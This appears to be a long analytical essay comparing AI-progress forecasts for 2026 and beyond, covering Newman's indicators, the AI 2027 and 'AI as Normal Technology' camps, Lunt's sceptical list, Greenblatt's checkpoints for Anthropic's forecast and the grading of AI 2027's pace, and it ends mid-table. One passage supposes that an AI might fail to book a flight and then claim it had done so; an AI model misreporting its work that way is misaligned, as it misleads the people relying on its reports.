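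Results are much weaker where the models have to decide for themselves. In Vending-Bench 2, which simulates running a vending machine, the models' final balance rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year, but the benchmark's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. AA-Briefcase gives models about a month's worth of office work, spread across thousands of untidy files, and the best model fully completed a task only about 3% of the time. Newman's example of work outside the chat window was drafting a company's next marketing campaign from its internal documents, which is much closer to AA-Briefcase than to writing an app.

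Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, has put models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that cannot cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Most new cafés run by people also fail, so the losses alone are weak evidence of how well the AI manages, and models from a year or two earlier could hardly have kept such a business open. Wiblin points out that nobody can yet say whether AI is improving faster at tidy tasks or at messy ones, and Newman's two scenarios depend on opposite answers to that question.

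Adoption is hard to interpret for a different reason. Newman cared about it because he thought AI would reach ordinary users only once it could adapt to a job as a new employee does. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $47 billion in May 2026 shows that customers find its products valuable, but not that the products can adapt in this way. Newman also said that slow adoption caused by regulation or inertia would not necessarily count against a short timeline, so low revenue would have been nearly as ambiguous.

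The larger model that Newman hoped to see by the end of 2025 came in 2026. Greenblatt says that by the time of GPT-5, companies had already done several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's without a leap in the overall pace of progress. Mythos, which is rumoured to be about five times the size of Anthropic's previous best models, did bring a leap. Over the next two months, Anthropic's progress seemed to return to its earlier rate, which fits a one-off gain from size better than a lasting acceleration, though two data points are too few to be sure.

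Of the ten indicators, only the one requiring a new technique has clearly failed, as far as outsiders can tell. Newman particularly wanted to see continuous learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, treated the lack of it as a sign that human-like AI was not close. He noted that a supply chain of companies was building practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel, and argued that this training would be pointless if models would soon be able to learn on the job.

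However, the failed indicator should count for less than Newman expected, because both of his scenarios assumed that good agents needed breakthroughs, and good coding agents arrived without one. Greenblatt objected to this assumption in a comment on Newman's post. He gave a 20% chance that by January 2027, which is next month, AI would make an AI company's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times as fast, and he thought that scaling up existing methods might be enough. He suspected that such a speedup would barely change Newman's view, since Newman was waiting for new techniques. Another commenter replied that research depends mainly on computing power and good judgement about which ideas to try, so AI short of AGI could at most double its speed.

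The evidence does not meet Newman's rule, since there has been major progress on only about six of the ten indicators, mostly in software. He also said that slow and unreliable progress on multiple indicators would be strong evidence that AGI was not around the corner, but progress in 2026 doesn't fit that description either. The slow scenario's predictions about long tasks, agents and investment have been wrong. Its central claim, that AI's gains will not carry over to work without checkable answers, has not been disproved.

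### What both camps expect before strong AGI

In a joint essay that Asterisk published in November 2025, *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" agreed that AI will behave like an ordinary technology until strong AGI arrives. They expect that when AI automates a task, the people who did it will probably move to other tasks. When it automates part of AI research, another part will become the bottleneck, so research will speed up, but not dramatically, as Amdahl's law implies. *AI 2027* added that things might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI if the last stretch of progress takes a long time.

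All five thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would match or beat the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Those benchmarks included tests of software engineering and AI research, as well as ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles designed to measure general intelligence. Yet none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They thought an AI might get lost in the website, fail to book anything and then claim to have done it, whereas a travel agent would be more likely to make a smaller mistake, such as choosing an inconvenient departure time. These two expectations are compatible because a system can do well on average and still fail in ways that no person would.

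They also expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would be unable to discover new science independently. The last expectation already looks doubtful, and if it fails, both camps will have been wrong. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a famous puzzle in geometry. According to Wiblin, it worked methodically through the possible approaches until one succeeded. Someone could object that mathematics is not science, or that one result does not show a general ability.

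The two sides disagree about what the shared evidence means. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks measure the wrong thing, so an AI with a superhuman score on software problems might still be unable to replace software engineers. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that test scores overstate practical usefulness, but by a smaller margin, and treats some benchmarks of AI research tasks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating that research. It predicts that someone will fix the kind of flaw that spoils a flight booking, plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor think this will take much longer. The flight-booking test will therefore be weak evidence for either side in 2029 but considerably stronger by 2035.

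*AI 2027* forecasts that companies will build strong AGI in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can do this, but they accept that their view will have failed if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within ten years.

The essay contains no equally plain statement of what would refute the other side. The obvious candidate is a company that hands all its AI research to AI and then improves its models no faster than before. A reader asked in the comments about a less extreme case, in which AI does 60 to 70% of the research work by 2027 but humans still have to supply the creative ideas. By the essay's reasoning, both camps would expect a modest speed-up in that case, so only a large one would distinguish between them.

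### What would change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds?

In their AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view and *AI 2027* as coherent worldviews that rest on different accounts of how technology affects society, not as two ends of a scale with sensible positions in between. Anyone who combines parts of each may end up with inconsistent beliefs. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. A person can still reasonably give each worldview a 50% chance of being right, which is different from believing a mixture of the two.

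Their account has four stages, which Newman laid out in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms start to use those products, and finally organisations and laws adapt to them. The earlier stages depend on lessons from the later ones, so none can get far ahead. AlphaZero, a chess program, needed only hours of play against itself to surpass every human player, but Waymo has spent about two decades on self-driving cars because it must test each improvement on real roads.

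Evidence about one stage may therefore be almost no help in judging the next. In slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan matches each stage to a measure: benchmarks for new methods, uplift studies for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for wider adaptation. Even surveys can mislead if they only count users. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. A rise in hours of use would be better evidence against the normal-technology view than a rise in the number of users.

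Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted a limit on AI ability itself in two areas. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans are close to the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that their claim was about human ability with the tools and training people have acquired, not about biology. In their view, chance sets most of the remaining limit on forecasting, so more computation helps much less than it does in chess.

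The predictions are useful because they would be embarrassing to get wrong, but they are flawed as tests. Neither has a date, so AI progress could refute them at any time but never confirm them. And because the humans in the comparison may use software, which improves as AI does, the two sides could disagree about whether an AI had beaten people or only people with old tools.

A better test may come from an early-warning system the two were already planning in 2025, which would show when agents have become capable enough to transform a particular field. They wrote that reaching such a threshold would seriously test their view, because only non-technical barriers would then be holding AI back. A change in the field within a year or two would count heavily against their view, while little change would be good evidence for it. The iPhone app experiment is part of CRUX, a project to run such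 trials regularly. *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026), from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, lists Newman as a co-author of the project's founding paper. Kapoor and his co-authors took the result as a warning about spam in app stores and told Apple a month before they published.

Narayanan stated his conditions more recently in a July 2026 keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) wrote that the normal-technology framework is correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity. He gave recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own better successors, as one way this could happen. He also argued, in the copy of the write-up in Machine Learning Times (2026), that people should take self-improvement seriously, but that no milestone a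 company reaches in its laboratory would be enough by itself.

The two statements are consistent, but they leave an observer with little to watch for early on. An announcement that AI had trained its successor would not count until the effects had reached the outside world, and by then most people would already see the change. Newman reduced the view to one prediction, that there is no fast route to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and one choice, that people will resist the temptation to take humans out of the loop. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call it as much a prescription as a prediction. Slow effects would therefore not prove the view right, because change could be slow even if a fast route existed, provided governments and companies followed their advice and kept AI under close supervision.

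### A sceptic's list for the end of 2027

Taylor Gordon Lunt, a programmer, thought the *AI 2027* forecast was absurd and decided that he could gloat about it later only if he put his own predictions on record. Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, listed about twenty. By the end of 2027, he expects:

- AI has not automated AI research, does not outperform most coders and is not meaningfully improving itself.
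- AI does not substantially speed up software projects, so nobody can make a 2025-quality computer game in a single month by July 2027, as *AI 2027* has it.
- Most people accept that large language models have reached a plateau, and discuss what should replace them.
- Models still make mistakes that a five-year-old would not, and produce important scientific breakthroughs only by accident.
- AI can beat a wide variety of video games that it has not played before, and the market for AI companions has at least doubled.

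His reasons come from a distinction between shallow thinking, which covers recall and step-by-step logic, and deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes a new and useful connection. He believes language models are good only at shallow thinking. GPT-3 was 96 layers deep but 49,152 units wide at its widest, so he argues that it cannot work through more than 96 steps before producing each word. He also argues that its width lets it store hundreds of half-formed versions of an idea instead of learning the idea once, which makes it hard to connect distant subjects. He compares a model's reasoning to solving a problem while losing your memory every ten seconds, with only the words you have written to go on. The comparison is too harsh, since these models can also draw on internal results from earlier words, but he is right that they compute each word in a fixed number of layers.

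Lifland replied in the comments that he agreed with most of the list in his median case. He too had regarded *AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile scenario, so he would have given an item such as "AI has not fully automated AI research by the end of 2027" about an 80% chance, while Lunt was nearly certain of it. If it comes true, the likelihood ratio is about 1.25 in Lunt's favour, which would raise an undecided person's confidence in Lunt's view only from 50% to 56%. Lifland disagreed mostly about smaller matters. For example, he thought AI might already be able to tell novel funny jokes.

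Kokotajlo then asked Lunt by what date he thought there was an even chance of a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as a company's best programmer, but much faster and with many copies running. Lunt said 2050, but called the number so uncertain that it was nearly worthless. The two men's forecasts are decades apart, but Lunt's list stops at a date for which both expect roughly the same things.

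The deadline for the list is still thirteen months away, and some of its predictions will never resolve cleanly. One is that Lunt will still believe AI improves his productivity by less than 25%, which only he can check. People can also disagree about whether AI is "meaningfully" improving itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but acknowledges that AI cannot yet design its successor on its own.

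The evidence available so far is mixed for him. The video games are going as he predicted. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after months of play, and that a newer Claude model finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. But the plateau he predicted has not appeared. Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines about 40 benchmarks, began rising two to three times as fast in September 2024 and, by Wiblin's account, was still rising at that rate in mid-2026.

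The unit distance result is the hardest to reconcile with Lunt's theory. The proof depended on a technique from a distant branch of mathematics that few people working on the problem would have known, and Lunt thought these models could not join distant ideas. His best reply is probably that everything the proof used had already been published, and that most mathematicians had not been trying to disprove the conjecture because they believed it.

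### Which expectations separate the sides

The table sets the main expectations side by side and marks the shared ones, which do little to separate the camps.

| Expectation | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor | Lunt | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared:** AI reaches expert level on most existing benchmarks | Possible | Possible | Expects more impressive exam results | 2027 or 2028 |
| **Shared:** AI still sometimes fails at simple everyday tasks | Would not be very surprised | Would not be very surprised | Yes, at the end of 2027 | End of 2029 |
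| **Shared:** No strong AGI yet | Probably | Yes | Yes | Start of 2029 |
| **Shared:** AI cannot independently discover new science | Yes | Yes | Only by accident, to the end of 2027 | Early 2029 |
| **Differs:** Language models reach a plateau | No, progress continues | Their view does not depend on it | Yes | End of 2027 |
| **Differs:** AI becomes reliable at everyday tasks | Plausibly by 2030, probably by 2035 | Much later | No date given | 2030 to 2035 |
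| **Differs:** Strong AGI arrives within a decade | More likely than not | No | Doubtful, with superhuman coders around 2050 | 2035 |
| **Differs:** Fully automated AI research causes a dramatic acceleration | Yes | No, outside bottlenecks remain | No clear view | When it happens |
| **Differs:** Humans still outperform AI in many jobs | Not after strong AGI | Yes, for at least 50 years | No date given | 2075 |

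## How can a company's forecast be checked before its date arrives?

Anthropic's forecast has the nearest date of any in this dispute, so evidence about it should come soonest. But the company said very little about what should happen on the way to powerful AI. In a November 2025 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt described what each part of 2026 should look like if Anthropic was right, what he himself expected, and how different outcomes would change his mind. The dates of three of his four checkpoints for 2026 have passed, and the fourth falls this month.

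### How firmly did Anthropic make the forecast?

Anthropic worded the forecast more strongly in some places than in others. On the web page announcing its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the document it submitted, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is a much weaker commitment and allows for the whole of 2027. The web page cites Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace", in which he made the still weaker claim that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

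The submission also contains a stronger claim, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", meaning before January 2029. Greenblatt took this to imply a probability of perhaps 80% by that date. Someone who believed that would probably also give mid-2027 a fairly high chance, although 25% would be consistent too. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly the same view. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic except Clark and Amodei with such short timelines.

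Greenblatt took Anthropic's forecast to mean a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027. Some of that probability must fall in earlier months, so he reasoned that Anthropic should have given powerful AI more than a 25% chance of arriving before October 2026. It did not arrive by then. If, under the slow view, there was almost no chance of it arriving that early, someone who started out 50% confident in Anthropic's view should now be about 43% confident, on this evidence alone.

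"Powerful AI" also needed a firmer definition. Amodei's essay describes a system that can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, carry out tasks lasting weeks, and run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt inferred the three kinds of automation in his July 2027 test from this description. He thought AI research and development (R&D) would be the easiest to judge, because AI companies will automate their own research as soon as they can and their employees will know when it has happened. A company could keep such a system secret, but he expected strong public evidence soon afterwards. He read "early 2027" as the first four months of the year and allowed two more to be charitable.

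### Amodei's prediction about code

Amodei had made one prediction with an earlier date. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. In November, Greenblatt believed the 90% prediction had not come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated.

Much of the difficulty is in deciding which code to count. Amodei did not say whose code he meant. The result also depends on whether the count includes scripts that programmers run once and throw away, because AI writes a larger share of those than of the code a company keeps. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, so even at Anthropic, AI had not clearly reached 90% by that measure eight months after Amodei's deadline.

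Even an exact count of AI-written lines would be weak evidence about timelines, because some lines take much longer to write than others. Suppose AI writes the easiest 90% of an engineer's lines, which used to take only 30% of the engineer's time. By Amdahl's law, even if AI wrote them instantly, the engineer would be only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast. Consistent with this, employees in Anthropic's 2025 survey reported only a modest uplift when AI was probably writing most of the code they kept. The share of code also can't exceed 100%, so "essentially all" could describe a company whose engineers are slightly faster or one that barely needs them.

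AI may also write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. A reader of an earlier Redwood Research post on the prediction doubted that this mattered much for code a company keeps, because developers in good organisations are responsible for the quality of what they submit. That is a fair point about quality, but code can be well written and still be of little use.

### Working backwards from March 2027

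To get better indicators, Greenblatt supposed that powerful AI would finish training at the start of March 2027, after fairly smooth progress. He also supposed that AI would greatly speed up AI research before then, since he thought the date would be very hard to meet otherwise. *AI 2027* described a similar path, so he borrowed its milestones and compressed their schedule.

Greenblatt estimates that *AI 2027* reaches powerful AI in September 2027. In October 2025, he thought the real world was about four months behind the story, at its June 2025 point. Powerful AI arrives 27 months after that point in the story, but only 17 months remained before March 2027. Dividing 17 by 27 gives 0.63, so he shortened the time between events to about 60% of what it is in the story. For example, a superhuman coder arrives six months before powerful AI in *AI 2027*, but about three and a half months before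 it in Greenblatt's path. He then adjusted some of the numbers by judgement.

The path mainly follows research engineers, who build and run the software behind AI experiments. The speed-ups below apply to their whole job, including design work and meetings.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Company engineering tasks that AI completes at least half the time | METR 50% horizon this implies |
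|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | 1 day | 16 hours |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | 2 weeks | 160 hours |
| September 2026 | 5x | Many months | 1,000 hours or more |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | n/a | n/a |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI R&D | n/a | n/a |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | n/a | n/a |

The last column uses a conversion that Greenblatt suggested. Because METR's tasks are tidier than the work inside an AI company, he guessed that a model's horizon on a company's internal engineering tasks is half of its METR horizon, so a one-day internal task corresponds to a METR reading of 16 hours. (The table assumes eight-hour days and forty-hour weeks.)

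For example, he expected that in June 2026 AI would usually succeed when asked to write efficient, production-ready software for running a large language model on an unfamiliar type of chip. By October or November, he expected it to usually be able to rewrite the Rust compiler (a large program that translates code into machine instructions) from scratch in another language, with similar performance.

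Progress on this path is extremely fast, with the length of tasks rising tenfold between March and June, or more than three doublings in three months. Greenblatt also assumed that AI at each level would speed up research more than he would have expected, because he thought Anthropic would expect it to. But the path is his reconstruction. Anthropic might have expected a smaller speed-up but also thought powerful AI required less further progress, in which case missing the checkpoints would count less against its forecast.

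### Why Greenblatt expected slower progress

Greenblatt predicted that in December 2026 research engineers would be about 1.75 times as fast and AI would typically manage tasks nearly a day long. He therefore expected December to look much like March does on the path. His prediction requires task lengths to double about every six months.

Trends were his main reason. The METR trend pointed to a 16-hour horizon at the end of 2026, when the path has AI doing virtually all research engineering. He also thought that tests much easier than automating a company's engineering would take another year or more for AI to master. He considered several reasons why trends might underestimate progress:

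- AI might speed up AI research well before it fully automates engineering. Greenblatt agreed that it would help, but he estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster.
- Each doubling of the time horizon might be easier than the one before. He thought this possible, but to meet Anthropic's date the effect would have to become very strong within about two doublings.
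- Somebody might make a massive breakthrough. He thought breakthroughs large enough to break the trend in automating software happened about once every ten years.
- The trend itself might be a poor guide. AI could barely do software engineering on its own eighteen months earlier and was now fairly good at it, so another eighteen months might be enough to automate the job. He had some sympathy with this argument, and gave a 15% chance that research engineers would be more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

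Even if AI fully automated engineering by then, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not. METR compares AI with good engineers, but AI has to beat the best ones to replace them all, and getting from one level to the other often takes more than a year. He also expected many uncommon, awkward skills that companies would have to train separately. Getting from automated engineering to powerful AI might take another one to four years.

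### What he said would change his mind

Greenblatt committed himself in advance to a response in each of four cases.

| What happens in 2026 | How he would change his forecast | How he thought Anthropic should change its forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is substantially slower than he expects | Longer timelines, and a higher chance that powerful AI is not coming soon | Dramatically longer timelines |
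| Progress is about as he expects | Slightly longer timelines, but more confidence that current methods will produce powerful AI within 15 years | Accept that its view has failed "pretty dramatically" and rely more on trends |
| Progress is faster than he expects but slower than the path | Shorter timelines | Probably longer timelines |
| Progress keeps up with the path through June | Much shorter timelines | Somewhat more confidence in its view |

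He gave numbers only for the last case. If research engineers were about three times as fast in June and AI usually succeeded at multi-week tasks, he would give full automation of AI R&D a 20% chance by early 2027, with a median of mid-2029. His probability for powerful AI would be 15% by early 2027, 25% by mid-2028 and 50% by the start of 2031. For the other cases, he gave only the direction and rough size of the change in his forecast, so nobody can check exactly how much he should have changed it.

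If everything went as Anthropic needed until June, Greenblatt's probability that its forecast will come true would rise from 6% to 15%, which multiplies the odds by only about 2.8. He would still expect the forecast to fail, because much of his doubt is about the final stage. His June checkpoint is therefore a better test of whether AI will soon automate engineering than of whether powerful AI will arrive on time.

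Missing the checkpoint would barely change his forecast. He did not say how likely he thought the path was to hold through June, but suppose he gave it 10%. If the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 is 15% when the path holds, that case would account for 1.5 points of his original 6%. The other 4.5 points would have to come from cases where AI is behind in June and then advances suddenly. Ruling out the on-time case would therefore lower his estimate only to 5%. This fits his remark that meeting the date would probably take a breakthrough.

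### Task lengths in 2026

METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March. Greenblatt's conversion halves these to 6 hours and at least 8 hours of internal engineering work. By that measure, AI reached day-long tasks roughly on the path's schedule and nine months earlier than Greenblatt expected.

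The conversion is a guess, and he loosened it in April. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) puts the gap between METR's tasks and internal ones at a factor of two or three. At a factor of three, a 16-hour reading corresponds to a little over five hours, less than a full day.

The path requires a METR reading of about 160 hours for June. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its series cannot show whether AI kept up with the path after March.

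In the same post Greenblatt admitted a clear error in his earlier predictions. For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas, he had expected a 50% horizon about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It now seemed to be about twenty times as long, and he thought more than a hundred times was plausible. AI does well on such tasks because it can write its own tests and keep fixing what fails, so it can recover from most mistakes. Claude wrote a C compiler almost entirely by itself in this way. In Greenblatt's own trials, AI did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on large software projects, although the code was low quality. On an AI research task that depended more on good ideas, it made only a few days' to just over a week's progress.

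This weakens one of his indicators. A C compiler is a smaller job than Rust's, but AI was clearly doing the same general kind of work by the spring, and the path did not require the Rust compiler until October or November. Someone who watched only for compilers would have thought Anthropic's forecast was ahead of schedule. But on the path, AI can do such work only after it has made research engineers more than five times as fast. In reality, AI could do a great deal of easily checked work while its poor judgement still held it back elsewhere.

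### How much faster are Anthropic's researchers?

The speed-up of engineers is closer to what Greenblatt wanted to measure, but outsiders must rely largely on Anthropic for evidence. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes a poll of 130 employees in March 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the technical report published with the model in April, gave a productivity uplift of about 4x. If that were literally true, Anthropic would have been well ahead of the path, which has only 1.8x in March.

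The LessWrong user wunan quoted a thread about an earlier Anthropic system card, in which heavy users of AI surveyed by the company reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. The thread's author noted that if these figures were accurate, even *AI 2027* and Greenblatt's path would have underestimated progress, and suspected that the figures were inflated. That seems more likely than Anthropic having quietly progressed faster than both forecasts.

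Greenblatt did not believe the 4x figure either. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about what it asked its staff. In the strongest sense, 4x means that AI helps as much as if every technical employee did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. A weaker meaning is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, though staff might never have attempted some of it without that help. METR (2026) separated the two in its own survey by asking about the value of people's work as well as its speed.

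Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that uplift in the strong sense was 1.55x for all staff and 1.75x for research engineering. If he became convinced that the true figure was 4x, his median for the Automated Coder would move from 4 years away to about 1.3 years, and his median for the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020 would move from 5 years away to 2.5. He also guessed that some people at Anthropic would lengthen their timelines if uplift turned out to be much lower than they thought. Uplift is therefore a crux in the disagreement over timelines, and Anthropic could help resolve it now by running a better survey and publishing the details.

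Even a true 4x would not make AI progress four times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Greenblatt's rough formula for the speed of research is

speed of research = (speed-up of staff)^0.55 × (increase in computing power for experiments)^0.45

With staff four times as fast and no extra computing power, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and one-third to larger training runs, so overall progress would be 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast. By the same calculation, doubling the pace of progress would take staff about 5.3 times as fast. Anthropic claimed that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, or about 40x. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this, unless the survey figure did not mean a real 4x speed-up.

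### What does eight times as much code imply?

Anthropic also reported that each contributor was merging about eight times as much code as before, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in a note published by METR that gives his own opinion, tried to work out how large the real gain was. He began with a standard economic formula:

research output = (amount of code)^b × (amount of other work)^(1 − b)

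Here b is the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI. If b was one half and AI didn't help with the rest of their work, eight times as much code would multiply output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes that researchers can partly, but not fully, substitute code for other work, such as thinking and planning. Kwa found that changing this assumption makes little difference to the result. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time coding as it gets faster, so to produce eight times as much code they must be coding more than 20 times as fast. That leaves them a lot of time for other work, and the result is 2.75x. If code is a very good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time on it, so eight times as much code requires a coding speed-up of only about 4x, and the result is 3.07x. When Kwa allowed for AI helping less with the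 most important code, he got between 2.3x and 2.7x.

All these estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Developers in an earlier METR experiment wrote longer code when they could use AI, by a factor Kwa puts at roughly 1.83. Correcting for this would lower his estimate to about 2x. Researchers may also produce code of little value, such as a tool that diagrams a project's tasks, or spend more time coding because AI has made it fun. Kwa still thought the true figure was probably above 2x and gave 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate. He warned that some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

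| Estimate | Who gets faster | Period | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey figure, Anthropic | Anthropic's staff, meaning of the figure unclear | Spring 2026 | 4x |
| Judgement, Redwood Research | All technical staff | April 2026 | 1.55x |
| Judgement, Redwood Research | Research engineers | April 2026 | 1.75x |
| Model based on code volume, Kwa | Researchers, from coding agents alone | April to June 2026 | About 2.5x |

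The path requires a speed-up of almost 3x for research engineers in June. Kwa's estimate is close to that, especially since engineers probably spend more of their time coding than researchers do. By Greenblatt's estimate, the speed-up in April was about what the path required for March, and it would have had to rise very quickly to reach the June figure.

In April, Anthropic thought that AI had fallen "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress and was helping much more with engineering than with research judgement. This is consistent with Kwa's calculation, using Greenblatt's formula for research, that a 2.8x speed-up of researchers would make R&D only about 1.8 times as fast.

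Later in the year Anthropic began publishing an R&D Automation Index. In September it reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figures need some independent confirmation. If they are roughly right, the share rose very steeply, but leading a quarter of the work under supervision was still far from doing virtually all of it, which the path requires by February 2027.

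### Which of the four cases does 2026 resemble?

The year looks most like Greenblatt's third case, in which progress is faster than he expected but slower than the path. By April, he estimated that the speed-up for research engineers had already reached the 1.75x he had predicted for December, and AI's task length was near his December figure too. Together with Kwa's higher estimate, this makes it fairly safe to say that progress beat Greenblatt's median forecast.

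In his April post for Redwood Research, he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, a change in the direction he had promised. Several models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and he expected much larger training runs to bring further gains during 2026. He added that his estimates were unstable and that AI's judgement was improving considerably more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks.

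It is harder to be sure that AI fell behind the path by June, because estimates of the speed-up vary widely and METR's tasks were no longer difficult enough. The evidence is clearer for the September checkpoint, when the path has research engineers at 5x. Kwa was more optimistic about uplift than Greenblatt, yet in July he wrote only that researchers might become 3.5 times as fast "in the next year or so".

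Greenblatt's reasoning therefore implies that Anthropic should probably lengthen its timelines while he shortens his. Clark's May 2026 forecast about AI that trains its own successor doesn't repeat or withdraw the company's original forecast, because it concerns a different milestone and a later date. The original forecast could still come true by the start of July 2027. Since the September checkpoint was apparently missed, that now depends mostly on a sudden jump in progress, which could not have been foreseen from Greenblatt's smooth path.

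## How is a dated scenario graded as time passes?

Greenblatt had to reconstruct a path for Anthropic because the company had published only a destination. The AI Futures Project published its whole path in April 2025, with numbers attached, and in February 2026 it checked how far the world had travelled along it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the method in four steps:

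1. Write a detailed, concrete story of how you think the future will go.
2. Wait a while.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the story. If they are, estimate how fast they are moving compared with it.
4. Make your forecast correspondingly faster or slower.

Comparing the pace of real events with a scenario's pace is meaningful only if roughly the same events are happening in roughly the same order, so graders have to check that first. If investors had abandoned AI in 2025, progress might have halved, but it would have made little sense to call the result *AI 2027* at half speed, because growing investment drives the whole story.

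### Measuring the pace

For a single prediction, the pace multiplier is the time the story took to reach a given level divided by the time the real world took. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion. In the story, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October. The story took two months and OpenAI took six, so the pace was 2/6, or about 0.33.

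A grader can also compare amounts of growth. If a quantity doubles in a year when the scenario had it quadrupling, the pace is log 2 ÷ log 4, or 0.5, because the quantity would take two years to quadruple at that rate. The two methods give the same result when growth is steady, but valuations jump whenever a company raises money, so the valuation grade depends on the method and the starting date. The group's own grade for valuation was 44%.

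The grade also depends on the date of the check. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached only 74.5%, which is 2.5 of the 13 predicted points, or 0.19 of the predicted pace. By the end of the year the best score was 81%. If the scenario's score rose in a straight line from April to August, it passed 81% after about 2.8 months. Covering 2.8 months of the scenario in nine months is 0.31 of the predicted pace, which is still poor but much better than 0.19.

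### Converting a pace into dates

*AI 2027* has takeoff, the period in which AI that automates AI research speeds up its own improvement, running through 2027. It starts when AI fully automates coding and ends with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Counting from April 2025, takeoff begins after about 21 months and ends after about 33. At 65% of the story's pace, those become:

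start = 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months, or December 2027

end = 33 ÷ 0.65 = 51 months, or about June 2029

This matches the group's published range of late 2027 to mid-2029. The same calculation gives quite different dates for other paces the group reported in 2026.

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Bottom of the main range, February | April 2028 | December 2029 |
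| 65% | Headline grade, February | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Note added in July, and Kokotajlo's figure in August | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | Top of the range, August | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The AI Futures Project adjusted the February dates because it expected computing power for training and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future. Including this slowdown in its forecasting model moved the predicted takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

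### How 2025 compared with the story

The February check covered 15 numerical predictions and used evidence up to the end of 2025.

| Measure | Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
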